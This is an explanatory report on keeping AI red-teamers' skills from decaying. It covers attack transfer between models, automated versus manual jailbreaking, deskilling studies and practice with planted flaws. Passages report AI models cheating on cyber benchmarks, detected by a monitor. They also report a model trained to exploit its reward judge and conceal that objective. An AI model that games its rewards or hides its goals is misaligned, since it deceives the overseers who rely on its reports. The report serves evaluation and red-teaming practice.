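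Something like this happened with scaffolds at the university contest, where Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the puzzles. With Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and weaker model, a commercial security assistant and a scaffold built for such contests both scored 1,100 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the assistant scored 4,900 and the specialised scaffold scored much lower, apparently because its fixed tools kept the stronger model from adapting. A tester who had worked only with the weaker model could reasonably have concluded that the choice between them didn't matter.

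Stored attacks also lose value. After their contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on a range of models. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of them worked, and on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because participants had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. But the collection included at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 came from that model. Even if every one of those worked when rerun, the success rate for the rest would be

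(0.45 × 2,679 − 369) / (2,679 − 369) ≈ 36%

which is still more than twice 16%. The new model had made much of the collection useless.

Some attacks carry over well from one model to another. Attacks from the contest behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which drew almost 2,000 people, also worked on models that hadn't been in the contest. How well an attack carries over seems to depend on which model the tester found it on. In the data of Dziemian and colleagues, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. For a team that runs few campaigns, skills practised on a well-defended model may therefore stay useful longer than skills practised on an easy one.

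A stored attack also goes out of date sooner than anything else a tester has. The person who wrote it usually knows why they expected it to work and what they would try next, so these figures probably understate how much of a person's skill carries over. Broad approaches last longer than exact wordings. Two of the three most successful strategies in the contest had been in the research literature for some time. A manager in China assumed the opposite and told red-teamers not to bother with anything already documented online because the engineers would have fixed it. But some flaws stay unfixed for years. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied one weakness of image classifiers for more than a decade with little progress.

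### Whether fast change makes absence cheaper or costlier

Forgetting should matter less when the knowledge goes out of date anyway, as when a specialist forgets a time limit that no longer applies. Many practitioners have been in the field for only a few months, which suggests that newcomers can become useful quickly. Perhaps a returning specialist can catch up quickly too.

On the other hand, someone who is away misses what their colleagues learn in the meantime, and may not realise it. A tester who tries last year's attacks on a new model and sees them fail may conclude that the model is safe. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily got past it, although earlier tests had put the attack success rate at 0%.

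Both arguments are right, because they concern different losses. Let *r* be the share of her old knowledge that the specialist still remembers, and *u* the share that still applies to the new model. Assume that she is as likely to forget the useful parts as the useless ones, and that a fully up-to-date tester needs as much knowledge as before. Compared with that tester, she

- remembers and can use *r* × *u*
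- has forgotten (1 − *r*) × *u* that would have helped
- has missed 1 − *u* by being away.

If half of what people learn is gone after 6.5 months, and they lose a constant fraction each month, then *r* is about 0.53 after six months.

| Old knowledge that still applies | Remembers and can use | Has forgotten | Has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Half | 26% | 24% | 50% |
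| A fifth | 11% | 9% | 80% |

As change speeds up, the loss from forgetting falls from 47% to 9%, but the total loss from being away rises from 47% to 89%. Nobody has measured *u*, the share of old knowledge that still applies, for AI testers, and it surely differs from one part of the job to another. The best remedy depends on it. Rehearsal can recover nearly all of the loss when most old knowledge still applies, but when only a fifth does, even perfect rehearsal would leave a tester with 20% of what she needs, and she would do better to spend the time with the new model.

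### Which skills last

Cybersecurity has been through several changes of technology, so it offers some guide to which practices last. Sinha and colleagues argue that its practices survived the arrival of the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and that AI red-teamers can adopt its methods for threat modelling, agreeing rules before a test and disclosing flaws responsibly. The techniques for triggering failures in an AI model have to be new. Majumdar and colleagues see red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, with policy experts, ethicists and subject specialists contributing alongside engineers. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), based on 28 interviews with early red-teamers, also claims that the basic ways of thinking will remain relevant as the technology changes.

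These are arguments rather than measurements, and some people disagree. Sinha and colleagues describe the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software and that making its testers adopt the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. That is a good reason to adapt the habits. For example, disclosure may need a longer timetable when nobody knows how to repair the flaw. Under either view, somebody still has to work out who might do harm and explain to the developer what went wrong.

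On that basis, the steps of a campaign divide roughly like this:

| Step | What lasts | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | How attackers choose targets and what they need | Where current models would help them |
| Test design | Making a score track the thing people fear | Which tasks are hard enough |
| Elicitation | Suspecting one's own method when a model does badly | Scaffolds, prompts and time limits |
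| Attacking safeguards | Forming an idea about a defence and testing it | Particular attacks, and what developers have fixed |
| Running tests safely | Agreeing limits and checking isolation | The settings of particular tools |
| Reading transcripts | Asking whether the model earned its result | What looks odd for this model |
| Judging severity | Who could suffer harm, and whether anyone could undo it | How far current models could take it |
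| Reporting | Stating how sure the team is, and disclosing safely | Very little |

Threat modelling, running tests safely, judging severity and reporting are mostly durable skills, while elicitation and attacking safeguards are mostly perishable. Test design and transcript reading are partly durable and partly perishable.

Durable skills can still fade. A tester may forget how to write a good threat model even though the method is still sound. The comparison with surgery works best for these skills, because the task stays much the same and the main danger is lack of practice. Some of these skills are also among those that testers practise least. At 2.4 campaigns a year, each member of the invented team would help write only two or three threat models and as many reports.

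## Loss of practice to automated tools

Testers can lose practice without taking a break. If software writes the attacks and reads the transcripts, they may take part in as many campaigns as before but do much less of the work themselves. Deskilling is the loss of skill that occurs when a tool takes over the work that maintained it.

Suppose each member of the invented team used to spend 60 hours of a campaign attacking the model by hand. At 2.4 campaigns a year, that was 144 hours of practice annually. If a tool now does nine tenths of the attacking, each person is left with about 14 hours a year, a loss that counting campaigns would not reveal.

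### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem is Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about people who run industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, which are mostly the routine ones.
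2. The human operator keeps whatever is left, including the abnormal cases, and also has to watch the automatic system.
3. The routine work had kept the operator in practice, so the operator's skill now fades.
4. When the system fails, the operator has to take over. Something has already gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual, and the operator has less.

If an AI tester's attack fails after a year of leaving attacks to a tool, she may not know whether the model is robust or her attack was poor. Operators of industrial plants have a similar problem. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then can't tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effects of their own clumsy control.

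The operator's thinking suffers too. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that they only really learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Those who controlled a plant manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no time for that.

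Checking an automatic system is also hard. A company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does it faster, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People's attention also slips after about half an hour of watching for a rare event. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

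Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She argues from earlier studies and examples, and doesn't measure how much skill anyone lost.

### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, 623 of them in the past year, but computers had done much of the flying. Only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automatic aids off, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

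The 16 pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. While approaching the runway without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to move the controls, they strayed from their assigned speed in 3 of 48 cases and never from their assigned altitude. They had more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. Seven of the 16 missed the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without a serious error. Nearly all could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they made their worst errors when they didn't consult the chart and think ahead.

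Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots three faulty instruments, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned them:

| Fault | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
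| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed a problem, but many were slower to identify it. Half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. An evaluator who has come to rely on a tool might similarly notice an odd result but not open the server log to explain it.

Nobody had tested the pilots in this study before they started using automation, so we can't tell how much skill they had lost. The errors are also hard to compare, since drifting ten knots off speed and missing a turn are different kinds of mistake. But an older experiment had similar results. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months (also the invented team's average gap), and found that they kept their skill at controlling the aircraft much better than their memory for procedures and other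 cognitive skills.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flights made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. But the study had 16 participants, and it is just as possible that inattentive pilots both daydream and make mistakes. Casner and colleagues also doubt that people can be made to pay much closer attention to a system that seldom fails.

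### Endoscopists and a polyp detector

Better-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. An AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' detection rates without the tool over about three months before it was introduced and three months after. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

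Before the doctors began using the tool, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

There are good reasons not to read this as proof of deskilling. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. Detection with the tool on was 25.3%, also lower than the earlier 28.4%, although the difference wasn't statistically clear after adjustment. If detection fell whether or not the tool was on, relying on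 it may not explain all of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less focused and less motivated when working without the tool. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from a computer. If the effect in the colonoscopy study is real, forgetting probably isn't the cause, because those doctors had 27.6 years' experience on average and still did 47% of their colonoscopies unaided. If Budzyń and colleagues are right, a tester on an AI team could become less attentive within weeks of getting a tool, long before any knowledge had faded.

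A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a detection tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

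| Doctors | Before | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without the tool, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a temporary loss of attention could have shown up in Poland and worn off in Norway. The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

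Little evidence supports the common claim that automated tools erode skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found that only the Polish study directly showed deskilling.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. People can usually relearn a lost skill quickly, but those who started work after the tool arrived never learned it and may not know they lack it.

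Studies of learners give mixed results. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar coding library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a quiz afterwards, that group averaged 50% and the other 67%. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may just have been keener to learn.

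In colonoscopy, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared only six endoscopists and reported better later results among those who had trained with AI. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool, but once it was gone they did no better than before they got it, after adjustment for their patients. They would normally have improved over those months, which makes it harder to say whether the tool helped or hindered their learning.

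The difference may come from how much of the task each tool leaves to people. A polyp detector marks a spot that the doctor must still examine and judge, so the doctor can learn from using it. A coding assistant can do the whole task. AI testing tools can be of either kind. A newcomer can learn from a tool that highlights a suspicious passage in a transcript, but not from one that returns only a score for the whole transcript.

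Because AI red-teaming is a young field, failing to learn manual skills may soon be a more common problem than losing them. Someone who joins a team now may never carry out a full campaign by hand.

### How people compare with automated attacks

The largest comparison of manual and automated red-teaming comes from Dreadnode, a company that runs a free website of AI security challenges. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. In most of them, users had to get a language model to reveal or do something it was not supposed to. Counting each user's work on each challenge as one case, users who automated at least some of their attempts solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Only about 5% of cases involved any automation.

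Automation did best where success depended on systematically trying many variations. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. In one automated session, 613 attempts failed before one worked, and most people would have given up long before then. People sometimes did better when a challenge needed a creative idea, such as a new way of framing a request. When they succeeded, they were also usually quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automation.

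In the paper's breakdown, people working by hand had a higher success rate than those who automated their attempts on five of the 30 challenges. But few users automated their attempts on any of those five, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

The 22-percentage-point gap probably overstates what automation adds. Users chose whether to automate, and people who can write attack software may be better at red-teaming in general. Mulla and colleagues also initially labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated, so people who tried a challenge briefly and lost interest counted against manual work. But the data end in March 2025, and today's automated attackers may have a bigger lead. In the 2026 experiment on the framing of red-teaming instructions, a more capable attacking model succeeded more often.

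Slightly more than half of the "automated" cases combined automated and manual sessions. These succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend that people come up with promising ideas and software try the variations. The figures don't show that this works better than automation alone, although people may have turned to a mixture when a challenge proved difficult, which would lower its success rate.

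### Should tools protect people's skill?

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers of red-teaming tools care too much about efficiency (more attacks for less money and time) and too little about the proficiency of the people who use the tools. Its main comparison is with content moderation. Social media companies automated much of that work to save money and handle more posts, and expected the remaining moderators to keep up. Many moderators left, and some sued. Automated filters also flagged harmless posts, which gave moderators more to check and less time for difficult cases.

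They would rather have tools that make people better at the work. For example, software could train newcomers on harmful material of gradually increasing severity, or take over the repetitive work of generating many variations of an expert's prompt, leaving the expert the part that needs thought. They also want red-teamers to have a say in what gets automated, and they expect people to handle harms that depend on local context better than standard tools do.

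This is a position paper without data, and the parallel is imperfect because much of the moderators' trouble came from poor working conditions. Handing over the repetition may also do harm. An expert who writes one prompt and gets back a success rate for 500 variations doesn't see how the model responded to each change, and seeing those responses may be how people develop a feel for the model. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on ways to combine people and tools, including scenario libraries and methods for calibrating automated tests against human experts.

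The opposing view is that manual skill is only worth preserving if it helps find flaws. There is no reason to keep a team in practice at marking multiple-choice tests by hand, for example, when a machine can do it. If software finds more flaws than people do, a small team might likewise do better to spend its time improving the software.

The strength of this objection depends on whether people and tools find the same flaws. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and, using the contest's success rates for illustration, the tool finds 70 of them and a person finds 48. If the tool also finds every flaw the person finds, the person adds nothing. If the two find flaws independently, both miss 0.30 × 0.52 ≈ 16% of the flaws, so together they find 84. If the person then gets out of practice and finds only 40, the total falls to 82. The person has lost a sixth of their skill, but only two more flaws are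 missed, and preventing that may well not be worth the effort of keeping up the skill.

But this objection holds only if the tool keeps working. If the tool's methods don't work on a new kind of model, or someone misconfigures the tool, the person's 48 or 40 flaws may be most of what the team finds. The person may also be the only one who can tell that the tool has failed. So the objection is strongest for kinds of attack where a team can easily confirm that its tool still works.

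### What people need to know to check a tool

Confirming that an attack worked is often much easier than inventing it. If a tool reports that it got a model to reveal a password, a person with little skill at attacks can check the claim by comparing the model's reply with the real password.

When an automated tool reports that it found nothing, the result is hard to check. The model may be secure, the tool may have tried only old methods, or a network fault may have blocked half its attempts. To tell these apart, a person needs to know what a competent attack looks like and what else would have been worth trying, and they may have to try a few attacks themselves. People lose this skill when the tool does all the attacking.

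Automated transcript review also depends on manual skill. The UK AI Security Institute checked its cheating monitor against cases that its staff had already found by reading transcripts. If nobody at the institute had been able to find cheating unaided, the staff would have had nothing independent to compare the monitor with. A team therefore needs at least one person with this skill, though it may not need many.

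People still have to model threats, design tests and judge severity. A tool that excels at finding ways to make a model swear doesn't help much if the main worry is fraud. These skills depend less on typing attacks by hand, but they still require knowing how models fail, and people have so far learned much of that by working with models directly.

### Reserving some cases for unaided work

The simplest way to keep people in practice with an automated tool is to have them do some of the work without it. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, but did not test the idea. Many airlines let pilots switch off some of the automatic systems now and then.

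No study here compares people who reserve some cases for unaided work with similar people who don't, so we don't know how many cases would be enough. The limited indirect evidence is only partly encouraging. The Polish doctors did nearly half their colonoscopies unaided, and their detection rate still fell. This suggests that unaided work isn't enough if people treat it as the less important half of the job, although the doctors' unaided cases weren't meant to protect their skill and other changes may explain the fall.

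The pilots' results suggest that it matters which tasks people do by hand. Eleven of the 16 sometimes flew with the autopilot off but left on the display that told them how to move the controls. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp, because the computer is still working out what to do. An AI tester who runs a tool's suggested attacks by hand would likewise get no practice at working out what to try.

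A small team could reserve the first two days of each campaign for manual attacks, before anyone has seen the tool's results. With 2.4 campaigns a year, each tester would get about five days of unaided attacking annually. This would also show whether testers find anything that the tool then misses, which the team needs to know to decide whether the practice is worth the time.

The team should choose at random which transcripts to reserve for people to read. If people read only what the tool has flagged, they never practise picking out a problem from ordinary material, and they can't discover what the tool missed. Reading thirty transcripts at an hour each would take 10% of the 300 hours that two testers have for a campaign. If 4.8% of transcripts contained successful cheating, as on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, the readers would expect to find one or two cases and would have a 23% chance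 of finding none. At the 0.3% rate on Cybench, the chance of finding none would be 91%. Reading the reserved transcripts can therefore keep people used to ordinary material, but it rarely gives them practice in recognising uncommon problems.

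## Refresher training, simulation and planted flaws

Real campaigns give a tester few chances to practise the hardest parts of the job. Armies, airlines and hospitals have the same problem with emergencies, so they practise on invented or old cases. The table lists the main ways of doing this and what an AI tester could gain from each.

| Kind of practice | What it exercises | What it leaves out |
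|---|---|---|
| Refresher training: a short repeat of something people have already learned | Set procedures, such as checking that a test environment is sealed | Anything that has changed since the first training |
| Simulation: doing the task in an imitation of the real setting | Several steps in sequence, often against the clock | Whatever its designer didn't think of |
| Deliberate practice: repeated work on one weak point, with feedback | One skill, such as getting more out of a model that does badly | Working out which skill the situation calls for |
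| Replay: redoing a past case whose outcome the organiser knows | Judgement, with an answer to compare it with | How current models behave |

A planted flaw is a known defect that someone puts into a test system or case to train people or check whether they find it. Any of these exercises can include one.

### Little and often, or one long day

In *Teaching Surgical Skills* (2006), Moulton and colleagues gave 38 junior surgeons the same amount of training in joining tiny blood vessels, either in a single day (massed practice) or in weekly sessions (spaced practice). A month later, the weekly group did better on most measures, including when operating on live rats.

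Results from older experiments are less clear. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) reviews three in which people kept a pointer on a moving target or did a similar task. Spacing made no difference in two of them. In the third, massed practice led to better results on three measures and worse results on the fourth.

Resuscitation is a more useful comparison for AI testers, because many health workers have to be ready to do it but seldom get the chance. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, randomly assigned 475 American nursing students to four practice sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. The 396 who finished had these average scores out of 100 at the start of a session, before they got any feedback:

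| Time between sessions | Chest compressions, first to fourth session | Ventilation, first to fourth session |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 62 to 90 | 18 to 88 |
| A week | 55 to 88 | 16 to 85 |
| A month | 55 to 83 | 18 to 78 |
| Three months | 60 to 81 | 23 to 68 |

The pass mark was 75. Every student already held a life-support certificate, yet on average they failed both parts at the first session.

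The apparent advantage of daily practice in the table comes from a comparison that isn't quite fair. Students in the daily group took their fourth test one day after their third session, while students in the quarterly group took it three months after theirs, so the scores mix how much people had learned with how much they had since forgotten. Oermann and colleagues would have had to test all the groups again after the same long gap to separate the two. The results suggest starting beginners with sessions close together, but they are weaker evidence about how to keep up a skill that someone already has.

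Moll, Riessen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training*, randomly assigned 35 working ambulance staff either to one full day of training a year or to about two hours at the start followed by 10 to 15 minutes every four weeks. After a year, the monthly group's score had risen from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 5, and the annual group's from 3.8 to 4.2. The gap was widest in leadership, teamwork and decision-making (4.8 against 3.9), which is encouraging for teams that want to maintain more than manual technique. The monthly group also started chest compressions sooner, after 13 seconds instead of 18.

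However, the monthly group had practised Moll and colleagues' final test scenario throughout the year, so some of its advantage must come from knowing the scenario. The two groups also felt about equally confident at the end, so staff in the annual group apparently didn't notice that they were worse.

Other trials differ on how often people need to practise. Anderson and colleagues found that nurses who practised monthly did better than those who practised every three, six or twelve months, according to *Advanced Clinical Neonatal Nursing Students' Transfer of Performance*. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between three-month and six-month intervals. A review of retraining in children's resuscitation, *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, reports that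 even two minutes of practice a month can help, but that frequent sessions can lead many people to drop out.

### Choosing an interval

A team lead can work out a first guess from two numbers: how fast the skill fades, and how much of it people must keep. If people lose a constant fraction each month, and half their gain in accuracy after 6.5 months as in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the share left after *t* months is

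share left = 2^(−*t*/6.5)

If the lead wants people to keep at least a share *m*, the longest acceptable gap is

*t* = 6.5 × log₂(1/*m*)

| Share people must keep | Longest gap |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 months |
| 80% | 2.1 months |
| 70% | 3.3 months |
| 50% | 6.5 months |

Suppose the invented team chooses 80%. Its average gap between campaigns is four months, so each tester needs one refresher, about two months after the last campaign. They would then start the next campaign with 81% of the gain, compared with 65% without the refresher. The biologist, who may wait ten months, needs four refreshers.

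This assumes that a refresher fully restores skill and that testers forget at the rate people forget physical skills, though they may forget faster or slower. An average also hides the weaker testers. If testers average one standard deviation above the required standard just after training, about 16% are already below it. If their skill then declines by 0.08 standard deviations a month, about 25% would be below it after four months.

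A cheaper alternative is to let the skill fade and retrain people just before they need it. Gawron describes Wright's 1973 survey of American army aviators, which suggested that excusing them from routine flying and retraining them later would produce better-qualified aviators for less money. In one study she reviews, commercial pilots whose skills had slipped needed only 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to regain proficiency.

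This makes sense for a planned campaign. If the team can hold only one refresher in a four-month gap, it should do so in the last week rather than the middle. But developers don't always give much notice, and a tester may have to give an opinion on somebody else's finding at any time of year. A team in that position also needs some practice earlier in the gap.

### Working on weak points

Practising one part of a task at a time may work better than repeating the whole task. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer argued that experts get good through exercises designed to improve a particular part of their performance, with immediate feedback and many repetitions. They distinguished this from doing the job and from playing for fun. The best violinists at a Berlin academy had practised alone for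 about 7,400 hours by the age of 18, good ones for about 5,300, and future music teachers for about 3,400.

Those figures come from the violinists' memories, and people who found that they were talented may have practised more. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, pooled 88 studies to see how much of the difference between people goes with differences in practice:

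| Field | Share of variance in performance that practice explained |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | Less than 1% |

A 26% share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and a 4% share to one of 0.2. Practice also explained a larger share in predictable activities, such as running (24%), than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency (4%).

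The last row, from Macnamara and colleagues, shows that hours of loosely defined practice predict little about who is good at a profession. It doesn't show that a well-designed exercise would fail to improve a team's evaluators, because if everyone improved by the same amount, practice would explain none of the differences between them. The dispute over these findings is also partly about the definition of practice. Ericsson objected that many of the studies didn't measure deliberate practice as he had defined it, since they counted activities such as group work and general experience. When he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed the data in 2019 with a stricter definition, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after a correction for measurement error.

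Ericsson's definition of deliberate practice is also hard to meet in AI testing. Violin teachers know which exercises correct which faults because generations of teachers have tried them, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about red-teamers. The closest a team can get is to practise one skill that allows quick, clear feedback. For example, an experienced colleague could take a task that a model can do, break the scaffold, and ask a tester to find and fix the cause of the low score. The tester knows within minutes whether the repair worked. A similar exercise for judging severity is much harder to devise.

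### From the simulator to the real case

Practice on substitutes is worth the time only if the gains carry over to real work. Cook and colleagues (2011), in *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education*, pooled 609 studies and found that the benefit was smaller with real patients than on the simulator. Compared with no training, simulation improved people's skills on a simulator by about 1.1 standard deviations, their behaviour with real patients by about 0.8, and the patients' results by 0.5. The effect on patients is still large, though almost any training looks effective when compared with no training.

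One of the best examples is training for shoulder dystocia, a rare emergency in which a baby's shoulder sticks behind the mother's pelvis after the head is out. *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (Draycott et al., 2008) compared births at a Bristol hospital before and after it required all its maternity staff to train on a mannequin. The share of babies injured in births with shoulder dystocia fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. Other things at the hospital may have changed in those years, but few midwives would have met enough real cases to improve that much without the mannequin.

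Moll and colleagues cite Wittig and colleagues' Danish study of 157 real in-hospital resuscitations. Team leaders who had trained on a simulator in the past six months interrupted chest compressions for less time, but years of experience as a leader made no measurable difference. The study did not assign leaders to training at random, so the keener ones may have signed up for it.

Practice can also be a poor replacement for the job. In 1967 Caines and Danoff compared military pilots who had flying duties with pilots who flew only to stay proficient. The second group had more faults in everything from take-off to navigation and landing, and those who had flown this way for two years or more had more faults than those who had done so for less time. An evaluator who moves into management and only joins the occasional exercise might lose skill in the same way.

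A simulator doesn't need to be realistic, at least for procedures. In another study in Gawron's review, 60 soldiers learned to operate a missile control panel. Some trained on a working panel, some on a panel with the power off, and some on a mock-up. All three groups forgot the same amount and needed about the same retraining. A team could probably rehearse its isolation checks with a printed list and a diagram.

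AI testers have an advantage over surgeons here because their real work already consists of running a model in an artificial environment on a computer. An exercise can therefore use the same models, tools and logs as a real campaign. The main difference is that in an exercise somebody already knows what is wrong with the model, and the tester is aware of this.

### Threats that aren't there

Airports have the longest experience of planting things for people to find. Threat image projection is software that inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener, the officer who checks the pictures, presses a button when something looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the picture again with the threat removed. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability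 and validity of threat image projection data* that the usual rate is 1% to 4% of bags. At the European airport they studied, the rate was 2.9%, and the system showed 728 screeners about 1.2 million fictional threats in four years.

Airports use the system partly to test screeners and partly to counter the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss what they seldom see. How well it counters that effect is unclear, because no study here compares similar checkpoints with and without it. At one large European airport, screeners missed about 12% of the projected threats, but we can't tell from that how many they would have missed without the system.

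Laboratory studies suggest that planting flaws should help. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers mixed known targets into a search for rare ones and gave people feedback on them, and people then missed fewer of the rare targets. The benefit seemed to come from people believing that targets were more common, not from the feedback itself. This may explain why studies of feedback seem to contradict each other. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* similarly explains the short retraining bursts described earlier, in which people got feedback only while targets were frequent and then kept expecting more of them. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake identity cards, feedback didn't fix the tendency to miss rare fakes and seemed to worsen it. When fakes are rare, accurate feedback reinforces people's expectation that they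 are rare.

The threshold model from the discussion of rare findings gives a rough estimate of how much planted flaws could reduce misses. Suppose 0.3% of transcripts contain a real problem, and a reviewer sets the threshold that minimises her total number of mistakes. She misses 97% of the problems. If the team plants enough flaws to raise the share to 3.3%, and she adjusts her threshold to match, she misses 75%. If a fifth of the transcripts contain a problem, she misses 38%, but she also raises a false alarm on about 4.5% of the harmless ones.

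In this model, planting a few flaws helps only a little, while a burst of many helps a lot. Small teams have another reason to prefer bursts, since they read few transcripts. If two testers share thirty transcripts per campaign, each reads about 36 a year and, at the airport's rate, would see one planted flaw. In an hour with twenty short excerpts, half of them containing a planted flaw, each would see ten.

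Planted flaws have to resemble real ones. The probe experiments found that people learned to look for features of the planted targets, so they might not get better at finding targets with other features. Some evidence from medicine also counts against planting. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting extra cases with cancer did no better than having two people read every film. A team that can spare a second reader may get more from that.

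### Models with a hidden objective

The closest AI equivalent of a planted bomb is a model deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated judge used in its training, even when users wouldn't want it. For instance, it might add chocolate to a recipe where it didn't belong. The model also learned not to admit this.

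Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong. Three could inspect the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Because only one team had such restricted access, we can't say how much the restriction contributed to its failure. But outside evaluators often have no more access than that.

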